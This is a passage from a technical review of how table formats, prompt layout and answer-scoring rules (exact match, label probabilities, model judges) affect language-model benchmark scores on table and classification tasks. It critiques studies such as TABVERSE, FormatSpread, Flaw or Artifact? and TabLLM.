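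This selection procedure largely determines how well the two models can do on images. The lowest possible average over the six attempts is 33%, when every easy question has four correct attempts and every hard question has none. The highest is 75%, when every easy question has six and every hard question has three. The six image scores in the paper average 60.2%. If both models had been much better at reading tables, the same procedure would have selected harder questions, provided the pool contained enough of them.

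Ahsan and colleagues write that the drop in accuracy from easy to hard questions confirms that the labels reflect greater demands on reasoning. But for these two models on images, the labelling rule guarantees a drop. The drop in the other models is better evidence that the hard questions are harder, though not necessarily because they require more reasoning. If a question's reference answer is wrong, or is worded in a way that models rarely reproduce, both models will tend to fail and the question will end up in the hard half.

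The selection also makes comparisons with other models unfair to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, because the hard half consists of questions those two tended to get wrong. The comparison of text formats doesn't have this problem, since each model answered the same questions in every format.

### Images against text

Whether images of the tables helped depended on the model and, in several cases, on the marking rule. Images might help because they show where each column begins, whereas a model reading text has to work this out from tags or separators. Each score below is an average over the HTML, LaTeX and Markdown versions.

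| Model | Image, exact | Text, exact | Image, relaxed | Text, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.3% | 65.4% | 71.6% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.1% | 57.6% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.0% | 49.3% | 42.7% | 54.5% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 48.7% | 46.2% | 54.8% | 58.2% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 42.1% | 37.3% | 52.5% | 48.1% |
| SmolVLM2 2.2B | 28.1% | 18.3% | 30.8% | 36.0% |

Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, scored about 10 points higher on exact match when tables were given as text rather than images, while SmolVLM2, a very small open model, scored about 10 points lower. The TABVERSE project page suggests that models such as SmolVLM2 read a visual layout more reliably than long structured text.

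The relaxed scores don't support this explanation. Six of the 13 vision-language models did better with images under exact match, but all of these except Ministral 3 did better with text under the relaxed rule. Those five seem to have given shorter, cleaner answers when the table was an image, and such answers score higher under exact match.

For SmolVLM2 and the two LLaVA models among those five, even this comparison is uncertain. Their text scores include values such as 17.63%, which are impossible with 700 questions marked right or wrong, so the scores must cover fewer questions. The missing questions were probably about tables too long for the models to process, and leaving them out would make text look better. The two InternVL models don't have this problem, and both go from scoring higher with images to scoring higher with text.

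GPT-5.2's 2.5-point advantage with text is also hard to interpret. The researchers chose the hard questions using GPT-5.2's failures on images, some of which would have been chance errors on a particular image. If fewer than half of the questions in the full pool were hard, the final set contains too many of these chance errors, which makes text look better by comparison.

Studies with other tables disagree about whether models do better with images or text. In *TeleTables*, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 77.2% from images and 85.6% from HTML. Giving it both closed most of that gap, but the prompt grew to 12,831 tokens. *Table Understanding and (Multimodal) LLMs* (2025) reports that images beat text by about 1–13% on average, depending on the metric. That advantage came mainly from two datasets, and on the others the results were similar or text was ahead.

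Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues (2025), in *Texts or Images?*, compared seven pairs of models, each with one that read text and one that read images. Whether text or images worked better varied with the size of the table and the complexity of the question. A method that chose between text and image for each question performed 10% better on average than always supplying both.

### Which row is row 0?

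The second part of TABVERSE adapts the 2023 structural-lookup questions. Ahsan and colleagues compared their usual prompts with "implicit" ones that left out the details about headers and indexing, but only for tables given as images.

For the question about the first cell, the usual prompt includes a note that headers don't count. Adding this note raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 83.8 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 94.8. For the question "What value is at row 2, column 1?", the usual prompt includes a note that indices start at 0, which lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 52.7 points. The paper reports these differences and the scores with the notes, and subtracting the differences from those scores gives approximate scores without the notes.

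| Task, on images | GPT-5.2, stated | GPT-5.2, not stated | Gemini 3 Flash, stated | Gemini 3 Flash, not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cell | 94.7% | 10.9% | 95.5% | 0.7% |
| First and last cell | 88.6% | 8.1% | 88.6% | 0.3% |
| Value at a position | 18.6% | 71.3% | 14.9% | 30.3% |
| Position of a value | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Cells of a numbered row | 3.1% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

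The first-cell result probably reflects an ambiguous question. The first cell of the patient table could reasonably be "patient", which is in the top-left corner, but the answer key requires "Ana", from the first row of data. Gemini 3 Flash scored below 1% without the instruction and above 95% with it, so it could find both the header and the first row of data but needed to be told which one to use.

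The fall on the position question probably has a similar cause. The paper describes the usual prompts as stating that headers don't count and that indices start at 0. But the printed prompts for positions and numbered rows state only that indices start at 0, with the explanation that "top-left is" row 0, column 0. In a table with a header, the top-left cell is a header cell, so a model that takes the explanation literally will number the header as row 0 and the first row of data as row 1. In the answer key, the header isn't counted and the first row of data is row 0.

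Here is what happens with the patient table.

| Question | Answer key | Correct if the top-left header cell is at 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Where is "58"? | row 2, column 1 | row 3, column 1 |
| What is at row 2, column 1? | 58 | 34 |
| What are the cells of row 2? | Chloe, 58, yes, no | Ben, 34, no, no |
| What is the name of column 1? | age | age |

A model that read every cell correctly and followed the prompt would be marked right only on the last question, where the header row makes no difference.

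Ahsan and colleagues recognise the problem in their error analysis. They describe models whose row numbers are consistently one too high, and models that return the row just above the one in the answer key. They kept a single convention for every model and format so that the benchmark would expose this sensitivity. It does, but the resulting scores can't be read as measures of how well a model finds a row.

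Field accuracy, another measure in the paper, suggests how common these near misses were. It gives half credit when one of two coordinates is right, while exact match gives none. On the "Where is this value?" question, GPT-5.2's field accuracy was 42.1 points higher than its exact-match score, so it must have got exactly one coordinate right about 84% of the time, twice the gap. Errors in the row number alone would produce this pattern, but field accuracy doesn't show which coordinate was wrong.

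The open models Gemma 3 27B, InternVL3.5-14B, Qwen3-VL-30B and Ministral 3 gained more from the stated convention on this question, each improving by 18–24 points. This may be because being told to count from 0 corrected their column numbers, and they then skipped the header more often than GPT-5.2 did.

### What stays low, and whether the models can't do it

Even with the usual prompts, no open model copied out a numbered row correctly from an image more than 12% of the time, and neither GPT-5.2 nor Gemini 3 Flash exceeded 6%. The project page gives averages across all models and inputs of 5.0% for copying out a row and 9.9% for locating a value, compared with 61.3% for naming a column. Ahsan and colleagues conclude that models understand overall column structure better than the precise positions of rows and cells.

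That conclusion doesn't fit well with GPT-5.2's other results. The model found the value at a given row and column about 71% of the time when the prompt left out the statement about indices, so it could usually locate a numbered row in an image. It also did very well at transcribing whole images into code. Its HTML transcripts scored 0.94–0.97 for cell contents on GriTS, a measure of similarity between two tables that runs from 0 to 1. A model that can write out nearly the whole table in order can presumably write out one of its rows, once it knows which row the question means.

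The results with text point the same way.

| GPT-5.2, on text | HTML | Markdown | LaTeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells of a numbered row | 84.4% | 25.1% | 3.5% |
| Value at a position | 86.0% | 34.8% | 17.2% |
| Position of a value | 53.3% | 14.8% | 7.0% |
| Name of a column | 94.8% | 96.2% | 97.6% |

Accuracy collapses only on the tasks that depend on row numbers. HTML marks header cells explicitly, so GPT-5.2 may have been more likely to leave the header out of the row count, which happens to match the answer key. In LaTeX, the header is just the first line, so it is natural to count it as row 0. The model still identified the first cell below the header in 98.4% of LaTeX tables, so it could tell the header from the data.

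The most telling result in TABVERSE may be on table size. When asked only for the number of rows in a LaTeX table, GPT-5.2 was right 84.4% of the time, and when asked only for the number of columns, it was always right. When asked for both in one reply, it was right 29.3% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.8% and 100% on the separate questions and 8.9% on the combined one. The new wording probably changed whether the models included the header, or how they laid out the reply, rather than making them worse at counting.

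Ordinary questions avoid this problem because people normally identify a row by its contents. "How old is Chloe?" has the same answer whether she is in row 2 or row 3. This probably explains why GPT-5.2's format spread was 0.7 points on ordinary questions but 80.9 points on copying out a row.

These tasks have other marking problems. The value "yes" appears three times in the patient table, so if the answer key lists only one position, the other two will be marked wrong. To copy out a row, a model has to separate the cells with vertical bars, and an extra bar at the end or a missing empty cell can cause an otherwise correct row to be marked wrong. Ahsan and colleagues found both kinds of error.

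Some models do seem to have trouble reading the tables. LLaVA-1.6-13B, an older open model, named the right column from an image about 37% of the time and found the last cell about 30% of the time. The header convention can't explain either result, because it doesn't affect column numbers or the last cell. For stronger open models, the cause of low scores is unclear. InternVL3.5-30B copied out 30.2% of numbered rows from HTML, compared with 84.4% for GPT-5.2. Its lower score could come from reading errors, a different way of counting or badly formatted replies.

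Scoring each reply a second time, with the header counted as row 0, would show how much of any low score comes from how the rows are numbered.

### How models process the different formats

Experiments on the internal workings of smaller models may explain why format matters so little on ordinary questions. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 models of up to 32 billion parameters on 2,000 test items, 500 from each of four datasets.

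A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and in each layer, attention weights determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. Wang and colleagues measured how much attention went to the table and how widely it was spread. They found a broadly similar pattern across the models, in which early layers spread attention over the whole table, middle layers concentrated it on cells relevant to the question, and later layers increased those cells' influence on the answer.

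To test whether this attention mattered, they blocked it in one quarter of the layers at a time. Blocking attention to the table in either of the first two quarters lowered accuracy by 44–65 points across the five models, so the early scan of the table is necessary, at least in these models. Blocking it in the last quarter lowered accuracy only slightly in Llama models but sharply in Qwen models.

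When the researchers switched the tables from Markdown to HTML, attention in the early layers became more dispersed. They suggest that HTML's many tags make it harder for the model to concentrate on specific cells. But their measure of dispersion, entropy, tends to rise with the number of tokens. If *p*ⱼ is the share of the table's attention that token *j* receives, then

entropy = −Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ.

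Attention spread evenly over *N* tokens has an entropy of log *N*. In Kim and colleagues' tables, HTML used about 1.8 times as many tokens as Markdown, so evenly spread attention would have an entropy about 0.59 (ln 1.8) higher in HTML. Some of the reported difference could therefore come from HTML's length, even if the model found the relevant cells just as easily in both formats.

The models' internal representations of the two formats became more alike in deeper layers. Wang and colleagues showed this with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data as a two-dimensional map. These maps can distort distances, so they suggest similarity but don't measure it precisely. Still, it makes sense that early layers would process the tags and separators, and later layers the contents, which are similar in both formats.

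*TABQAWORLD* (2026) gives another reason not to assume that attention to formatting lowers accuracy. JSON drew more attention to formatting than LaTeX or Markdown did, but accuracy on table questions was slightly higher with JSON. It helped with lookups, probably because it repeats the column name beside each value, but did worse on calculations that went through several rows in order.

Wang and colleagues also compared the effect of format with that of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Each score below is computed on all 2,000 test items and has a 95% confidence interval of about ±2 points.

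| Model | Markdown, direct | HTML, direct | Markdown, with reasoning | HTML, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.2% | 61.4% | 67.2% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.0% | 58.0% | 62.4% | 58.4% |
| Table-R1-7B | 69.8% | 70.3% | 82.3% | 81.6% |
| Table-R1-8B | 70.9% | 69.9% | 82.3% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 66.3% | 68.4% | 70.2% | 72.1% |

With direct answers, Markdown and HTML differed by about one point on average, and neither was consistently better. Asking for reasoning raised scores by an average of 7.7 points with Markdown and 6.5 with HTML. The two Table-R1 models, whose developers had used reinforcement learning to make them better at working with tables, gained the most. Someone using one of these models with limited time would do better to ask for reasoning than to convert the tables.

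The paper calls every gain from reasoning statistically significant because the confidence intervals don't overlap. This is wrong for Llama 3.1 8B with HTML, which gained only 0.4 points and has intervals that overlap almost completely. Qwen3-30B's intervals also overlap slightly, but its gains of nearly 4 points are still unlikely to be due to chance.

Llama 3.1 8B is also the main exception to the finding that format hardly matters. With reasoning, it scored 4 points higher on Markdown than on HTML. This is the largest difference among ten format comparisons, so some of it may be luck. If the difference is real, testing only direct answers would not have revealed it, because there the model scored a point higher on HTML.

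## Changing only separators and spacing, and the dispute over how answers are scored

Rewriting a Markdown table as HTML changes several things at once, including the length of the prompt and the distance between a value and its column name. If Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy changes by four points, it is hard to tell which of these was responsible. Other experiments change far less, sometimes only a colon or a capital letter. Most use text tasks, such as classifying a passage or answering a multiple-choice question, but they are relevant to tables because they separate the effect of layout from that of content. They also started a dispute about whether models' answers depend on layout or whether scoring scripts often mark correct answers as wrong.

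### A grammar of equivalent prompts

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) introduced FormatSpread, a tool that generates many versions of a prompt and estimates the gap between the best and worst scores. The models they tested are now outdated, but later researchers still use their definition of spread and many of their tasks.

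In their grammar, a prompt consists of fields. Each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. Another string joins one field to the next. The grammar can change the separators, the joining strings and the capitalisation of the descriptors. If the prompt lists options, it can also switch between A, 1 and I, or between "(A)" and "[A]". Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same descriptors in the same order, ignoring capitals. Applied to Dev's row from the patient table, the grammar could produce these three:

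```
age: 66; smoker: yes; stroke:

AGE - 66 || SMOKER - yes || STROKE -

Age:: 66
Smoker:: yes
Stroke::
```

A few rules exclude layouts that nobody would write, such as a line break after every descriptor but none between fields. Changes apply throughout the prompt, so if the options become I and II, the instruction and the worked examples also refer to I and II. The wording, the examples and their order stay fixed. The format spread is the best accuracy minus the worst across these equivalent formats.

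Trying every format on every test item is expensive. With 320 formats and 2,500 items, it would take 800,000 evaluations. FormatSpread treats the search as a bandit problem, which takes its name from slot machines: a gambler wants to find the machine that pays best without spending too many coins on the others. It works as follows:

1. For each format, the program keeps a probability distribution over its true accuracy. After *S* right answers in *N* trials, this is Beta(α + *S*, β + *N* − *S*), where α and β encode a starting guess based on the task's original format.
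2. It draws one random value from each distribution.
3. It tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new items and updates that format's distribution.
4. When half the budget is gone, it starts looking for the worst format, now picking the lowest draw each time and keeping all the earlier results.

A format with few trials has a wide distribution, so it will sometimes get an extreme draw and be tested again, unlike a format with many middling results. This method, called Thompson sampling, came within 1 point of the true spread with 51,200 evaluations. Dividing the same number of evaluations evenly among the formats came within 4 points.

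Sclar and colleagues tested whether one could start with a decent format and improve it by changing one thing at a time, keeping whatever helps. They looked at sequences of three formats, each one change away from the last. If accuracy varied smoothly, it would rise twice in a row or fall twice in a row more often than the 33% expected from three scores in random order. It did so in 32–34% of sequences, so the formats one change away from a good one are no more promising than any others.

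### Large spreads in older models

The main experiment covered 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five examples per prompt and ten random formats per task. The models were three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5. Sclar and colleagues mostly determined a model's answer by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the possible labels.

The paper's best-known figure, a spread of 76 points for Llama 2 13B, is a maximum for one task. The median spread across tasks, models and numbers of examples was 7.5 points, and some of that is due to chance. On 1,000 items, a model that guessed randomly between two labels, independently for each of ten formats, would show a spread of about 5 points.

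The spread also depends on how many formats researchers try. Sclar and colleagues later searched 320 formats for the two models most expensive to run.

| Spread over 320 formats, in points | Llama 2 70B, one example | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Median task | 17.1 | 6.4 |
| Top quarter of tasks, at least | 29.2 | 14.8 |
| Largest | 87.6 | 56.2 |

The largest spread in the paper is therefore 87.6 points, not 76. The two columns don't compare the models fairly, because the researchers couldn't get GPT-3.5's full probabilities and had to match its generated text instead.

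Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning all left substantial spreads. Llama 2 70B with five examples still had a spread of at least 31.0 points on a quarter of the tasks, slightly more than with one example. Falcon-7B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of Falcon-7B, also remained sensitive. These results don't rule out that the three changes help somewhat.

Spreads this large can change which model looks better. When either Llama 2 13B or 70B led the other by at least 2 points with one format, switching to another format gave the other model a lead of at least 2 points about 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant. A benchmark's designer couldn't fix this by finding the right separator, because a format that does better with one model may do worse with another. When one format did worse than another with Llama 2 7B, it also did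 worse with Llama 2 13B only 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### A right answer that the script marks wrong

Sclar and colleagues found some evidence that the scoring method mattered. When they checked whether the start of the model's reply matched the expected answer, instead of comparing label probabilities, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Some formats led models to give answers that weren't allowed. For the Falcon models, the correlation between a format's accuracy and its share of allowed answers was 0.93–0.96, so their accuracy depended largely on whether they gave an allowed answer. For the smaller Llama 2 models, the correlation was 0.64–0.76.

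In one of the paper's examples, the task was to sort passages into four types of stereotype. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% when the researchers scored answers by comparing label probabilities. When they scored by matching the generated text, removing the colons lowered accuracy from 61.2% to 33.2%. If both comparisons used the same model, the scoring method determined which format looked better. Random guessing among four labels would score about 25%, so the 4.3% also suggests that the model strongly favoured particular wrong labels.

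Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that scoring rules account for much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. In one of their examples, the reference answer is "50 years" and a model replies "Fifty years". Exact match rejects this correct answer, and token F1 gives it only 0.5. If one template elicits digits and another elicits words, the score will change even though the answers mean the same thing. On table questions, relaxed matching removed Qwen3-30B's apparent preference for HTML.

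They instead used a judge, a second language model that is given the question, the reference answer and the reply, and assesses whether the reply means the same thing as the reference answer. They tested seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. The templates varied more than Sclar and colleagues' formats did, because they also differed in how the instruction was worded and how the answer was requested.

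To see whether the models kept the same order, the researchers ranked them under each template and computed Spearman's rank correlation for every pair of templates. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated. The most quoted result, a rise from 0.31 to 0.92, comes from four open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. (The lower figure is 0.30 in the paper's detailed results.) Each row below compares the two marking methods on the same models.

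| Benchmark | Models | Standard rule | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

ARC-Challenge shows the largest gain. On GPQA Diamond, rankings of the four open models were still fairly unstable with a judge, though with only four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation to 0.8. The sixth benchmark, SimpleQA, had no standard rule to compare.

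The MATH result suggests that tolerant marking matters most, and that it doesn't always require a language model. The standard script for MATH simplifies expressions and checks whether two are equivalent, and it gave rankings as stable as the judge's. A script could mark the answers to many table questions this way, including numbers, dates and yes-or-no labels.

On multiple-choice questions, Hua and colleagues' standard rule compared the probabilities of the answer options, much as Sclar and colleagues had done to avoid invalid replies, so failure to parse wasn't really the problem. Tests of Gemma 2 9B show how much results can differ. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, almost the same set that Sclar and colleagues had used.

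| Gemma 2 9B | Marking method | Standard deviation across formats |
|---|---|---|
| Seleznyov and colleagues, 52 tasks | Label probabilities | 1.5 points |
| Seleznyov and colleagues, 52 tasks | Exact match on the reply | 16 points |
| Hua and colleagues, ARC-Challenge | Label probabilities | 28 points |
| Hua and colleagues, ARC-Challenge | Model judge | 0.5 points |

Comparing probabilities was the steadier scoring method in Seleznyov and colleagues' study but very unsteady in Hua and colleagues', probably because the prompts differed. Seleznyov and colleagues included two worked examples, which show the model that a bare label comes next. Hua and colleagues' multiple-choice templates have no examples, and one specifies the reply "I have chosen option [choice]". That reply naturally starts with "I", so a script that looks for A, B, C or D as the next word is comparing four unlikely continuations.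 Gemma's accuracy fell as low as 25% under the standard rule, the level expected from guessing among four options.

When the judge scored the answers, Gemma's accuracy on ARC-Challenge barely changed. Hua and colleagues report a range of 0.17, but 12 scores with a standard deviation of 0.005 can't differ by more than about 0.024, so the intended figure was presumably 0.017.

They also tested an older model to see whether newer models had outgrown the problem. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, an instruction-tuned model from 2023, switching from the standard rule to the judge cut the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%, because the rule had marked right answers wrong for that model too.

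Individual answers can change even when the average score is stable. Three students marked replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the model was right under every template or wrong under every template. On the other 27%, the result varied with the template, and on GPQA Diamond it varied for 48% of the questions. These gains and losses mostly cancel out in the benchmark score, but they would matter to someone who asks about one table and has only one prompt.

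### Judges respond to wording too

A language model that replaces a script to score answers may itself be sensitive to its prompt. Replying directly to Hua and colleagues, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested this in *JudgeSense*. They gave 25 judges 880 items, each under two instructions that differed only in wording. For example, one instruction asked "Is this statement factually correct?" and another asked "Is the following statement accurate?", and both required a yes or a no.

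A judge may also give different verdicts when it sees the same instruction twice, so they repeated each prompt and subtracted that noise:

cost of rewording = agreement across wordings − agreement on the repeated prompt.

When Claude Haiku rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, it gave the same rating 99.8% of the time when the instructions were repeated and 79.2% of the time when they were reworded, which is 20.6 points lower. On average, rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 points for coherence, 5.7 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better of two replies and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. After the researchers allowed for the fact that models from the same company tend to behave alike, only the drops for coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded their threshold of 2 points. They also acknowledge that no independent person or model checked whether the paired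 instructions were equivalent, so a judge might reasonably treat some of them differently.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to choose the better of two replies, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the same question. In a smaller test with ten questions and two judges, switching to an equivalent judging prompt changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases, which is probably five out of 20. Yagubyan had deliberately picked replies of nearly equal quality, and with 20 trials per prompt, the majority verdict on such close pairs can change by chance.

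Neither study undermines Hua and colleagues' main result, because their judge had a much easier task. It was given a reference answer and only had to decide whether, for example, "Fifty years" meant "50 years". Its verdicts agreed closely with the students' overall (Cohen's kappa of 0.92), though agreement fell to 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where the students also disagreed more among themselves. Hua and colleagues also used the same judging prompt for all 12 templates of a benchmark, so the judge's sensitivity to the wording of that prompt is unlikely to have created or hidden much of a difference between templates. This sensitivity would be a bigger problem if two laboratories compared scores from different judging prompts.

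The choice of judge mattered slightly. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

### When software has to read the reply

A judge can accept "I have chosen option B" when the expected reply is "B", but a program that expects a single letter can't process it. If a hospital's software loads a model's replies straight into a database and can't read one of them, marking that reply as correct because the diagnosis is right would overstate how well the system works.

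This matters most when the answer is itself structured data. In named entity recognition, a model has to find the names of people, places or other things in a text. In slot filling, it has to extract details such as the destination and date from a spoken travel request. The same answer can take several forms. For the sentence "Chloe flew to Oslo", two of them are:

```
{"person": ["Chloe"], "place": ["Oslo"]}

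[Chloe | PERSON] flew to [Oslo | PLACE]
```

In *Format Matters*, Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues (2026) tested 13 instruction-tuned open models on seven benchmarks, asking them to give these answers in JSON, XML or inline key-value pairs. Changing only the requested format moved F1 by 2 to 46 points, depending on the model and dataset. F1 here is calculated over extracted items rather than words.

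Fine-tuning a model for a task doesn't necessarily remove its sensitivity to format. *Lost in Formatting*, by Ravikumar, Ibrahim and Batista-Navarro, reports more than 280 experiments with models fine-tuned to extract information. In some cases, changing only the output format shifted F1 by over 40%, and no format was best in all cases.

Two smaller comparisons gave opposite results for JSON and inline formats. In *LLMs are Better Than You Think* (2025), JSON beat inline tags on the NCBI dataset by 6.3 points with GPT-4o-mini and by 2.6 with the stronger GPT-4o. In *OpenNER 1.0* (2024), the 32-billion-parameter model Aya-Expanse scored 61.5 with JSON and 67.4 with inline markers on English news. Adding five examples to the inline prompt raised the score to 74.9, a slightly larger gain than from changing the format. *OpenNER 1.0* did not test JSON with examples, which might have narrowed the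 gap.

A low F1 in these tests can come from a reply that the parser can't read or from a readable reply with the wrong contents. The requested format can affect both. Inline markers require the model to copy the whole sentence unchanged, while JSON requires correct brackets and quotation marks and doesn't record where each name appears. Reporting the share of readable replies and their accuracy separately would show which problem lowers F1 more.

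The remedy depends on the cause. Software can force a model to produce valid JSON by blocking any token that would break the syntax, but the contents can still be wrong. Lepagnol and colleagues suggest trying each format on a small development sample for every combination of model and dataset. If a different format then raises F1 by 46 points, the original score was a poor measure of the model's ability to find the names, though it accurately measured how well the original system would have worked.

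### Newer models, and whether examples help

Larger and newer models seem to be much less sensitive to separators and spacing. Seleznyov and colleagues ran four models on ten of their tasks, with two examples per prompt. The spread in this table is averaged over those tasks.

| Model | Accuracy | Format spread |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.5% | 19.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 16.1 points |
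| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 points |

On individual tasks, the spread could still reach 8–10 points for GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek V3, both since replaced by newer models. Some of the large models' advantage may come from giving answers in the expected form more reliably, rather than from choosing answers more consistently. For all eight open models in the study, which had up to 9 billion parameters, scores varied less across formats when the researchers compared label probabilities than when they matched generated text. For Qwen2.5-7B, the standard deviation fell from 7 points to 2.

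The evidence on in-context examples is more mixed. In *DOVE*, Habba, Arviv and colleagues released 250 million predictions on multiple-choice questions from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They took 7,800 questions from 78 datasets and varied five parts of the prompt: the option labels, the separators between options, the order of the options, the wording of the instruction and the number of examples (none or five). This produced over 6,500 versions of each question.

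DOVE is a useful check on Hua and colleagues because it also marks answers leniently, treating the option closest in meaning to the model's reply as its answer. Scores still differed widely between prompts, most of all for OLMo, an open model whose accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, ranged from 1% to 99%.

That range is probably not due to punctuation. One of the option orders in DOVE puts the correct answer first for every question. A model that always picked the first option would score 100% with that order and close to zero with an order that never put the correct answer first. Sensitivity to the answer's position is a real weakness, but it is separate from sensitivity to layout. Effects are smaller when averaged over the other parts of the prompt. For example, the difference between instruction wordings for Mistral 7B is 8 points.

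Habba and colleagues found that five examples consistently made scores more stable than none. The gap between the best and worst prompts still exceeded 20 points on every dataset they plot for this comparison, but chance could account for much of it, because each score covers only 100 questions and there are more than 3,000 prompts with examples. If a model had an even chance of answering each question correctly, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 35 points.

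Sclar and colleagues, by contrast, found little benefit in going from one example to five. The two findings are compatible if the first example provides most of the benefit by showing where the answer goes and what it looks like. GPT-3.5's table-lookup scores fell sharply when Microsoft's researchers removed their single example, which fits this explanation. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* compared 50 open models and also found that examples reduce sensitivity, as do larger size and supervised fine-tuning. It measured changes in how parts of the input combine to affect the output, rather than changes in accuracy.

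DOVE also includes questions that a model got wrong under every version of the prompt. These failures may reflect a real limit of the model, which trying a few thousand more separators is unlikely to overcome, but a wrong answer key would produce the same pattern.

Seleznyov and colleagues compared several ways to reduce format sensitivity in models that still show it. Fine-tuning on prompts in varied formats raised accuracy but significantly reduced the spread in only one of eight models. Averaging the label probabilities over several formats reduced it in four, but lowered accuracy somewhat because one bad format could spoil the average. A majority vote over formats worked better for the two large models, cutting the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3 without lowering accuracy.

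The most effective remedy for the small models was batch calibration, which significantly reduced the spread in six of the eight and raised accuracy in all of them. For each label *y*, it takes the model's log-probability for the current item and subtracts the average for that label over a batch of *B* items:

score(*y*) = log *p*(*y* | *x*) − (1/*B*) Σ log *p*(*y* | *x*ᵢ).

If an extra space doubles the ratio of "yes" to "no" for every patient, the difference between the two labels' averages rises by the same amount as the difference for each patient, so the subtraction cancels the effect. This works so often that much of the spread in small models seems to come from a general shift towards one label rather than from changes specific to each item.

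The subtraction also removes a preference for one label when that preference is correct. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one class 90% of the items in their tasks, batch calibration's performance fell more than any other method's. In a table where only 5% of patients have had a stroke, a model is right to favour "no", and the subtraction would push it towards predicting strokes that didn't happen.

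## Predicting labels from table rows: column names, task descriptions and worked examples

Column names carry information about the answer, unlike separators and spacing. When predicting strokes, a model that reads "smoker: yes" can use what it learned in training about smoking and strokes, which it can't do with "x2: yes". Hiding the column names or leaving out a description of the task can lower the score of even a model that reads every row perfectly. Worked examples might make up for both, since they show how the columns relate to the label.

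### Shuffled names and shuffled values

*TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of how the way a table row is written as text affects a model's predictions. It compared nine of these formats, called serialisations, on T0, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters. Two filled in fixed templates, three had a language model write the text, and four removed or scrambled part of the information. T0 is now obsolete, but few later studies scrambled the tables so thoroughly.

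The next table shows five of the nine, applied to Dev, the 66-year-old smoker from the patient table. Each score is the average ROC-AUC over nine public datasets on subjects such as income, credit risk and heart disease.

| Version | Dev's row | No training rows | 16 training rows | 256 training rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | The age is 66. The smoker is yes. | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| List | age: 66, smoker: yes | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
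| Values only | 66, yes | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Shuffled names | smoker: 66, age: yes | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Shuffled values | age: 31, smoker: no | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

For the last two columns, which the paper calls "few-shot", the researchers fine-tuned T0 on the 16 or 256 labelled rows and then showed it one unlabelled row at a time. The prompts contained no solved examples, so these results don't show how many examples a prompt needs.

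Without fine-tuning, T0 depended heavily on column names. Removing them lowered the average score from 0.63 to 0.55, and attaching them to the wrong values lowered it to 0.52, close to guessing. Rewording the question mattered much less, with a standard deviation across five wordings of at most 0.04 on any dataset.

Shuffling the values pushed the average score below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. The shuffle was consistent, so every "doctorate" in the income dataset, for example, became the same other level of education. T0 apparently still treated "doctorate" as a sign of high income, although the word now described different people. Its score on that dataset fell from 0.79 to 0.26. A model that ignored the values would have scored about 0.5, so the low score is evidence that T0's predictions relied on the values' usual meanings.

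Hegselmann and colleagues also checked which features T0 relied on in the income dataset. They fitted one logistic regression, a simple model that gives each feature a weight, to T0's predictions and another to the true labels. In the first regression, the five features with the largest weights were capital gains and four kinds of degree. All five were among the top seven in the second, though the first gave a master's degree more weight than a doctorate.

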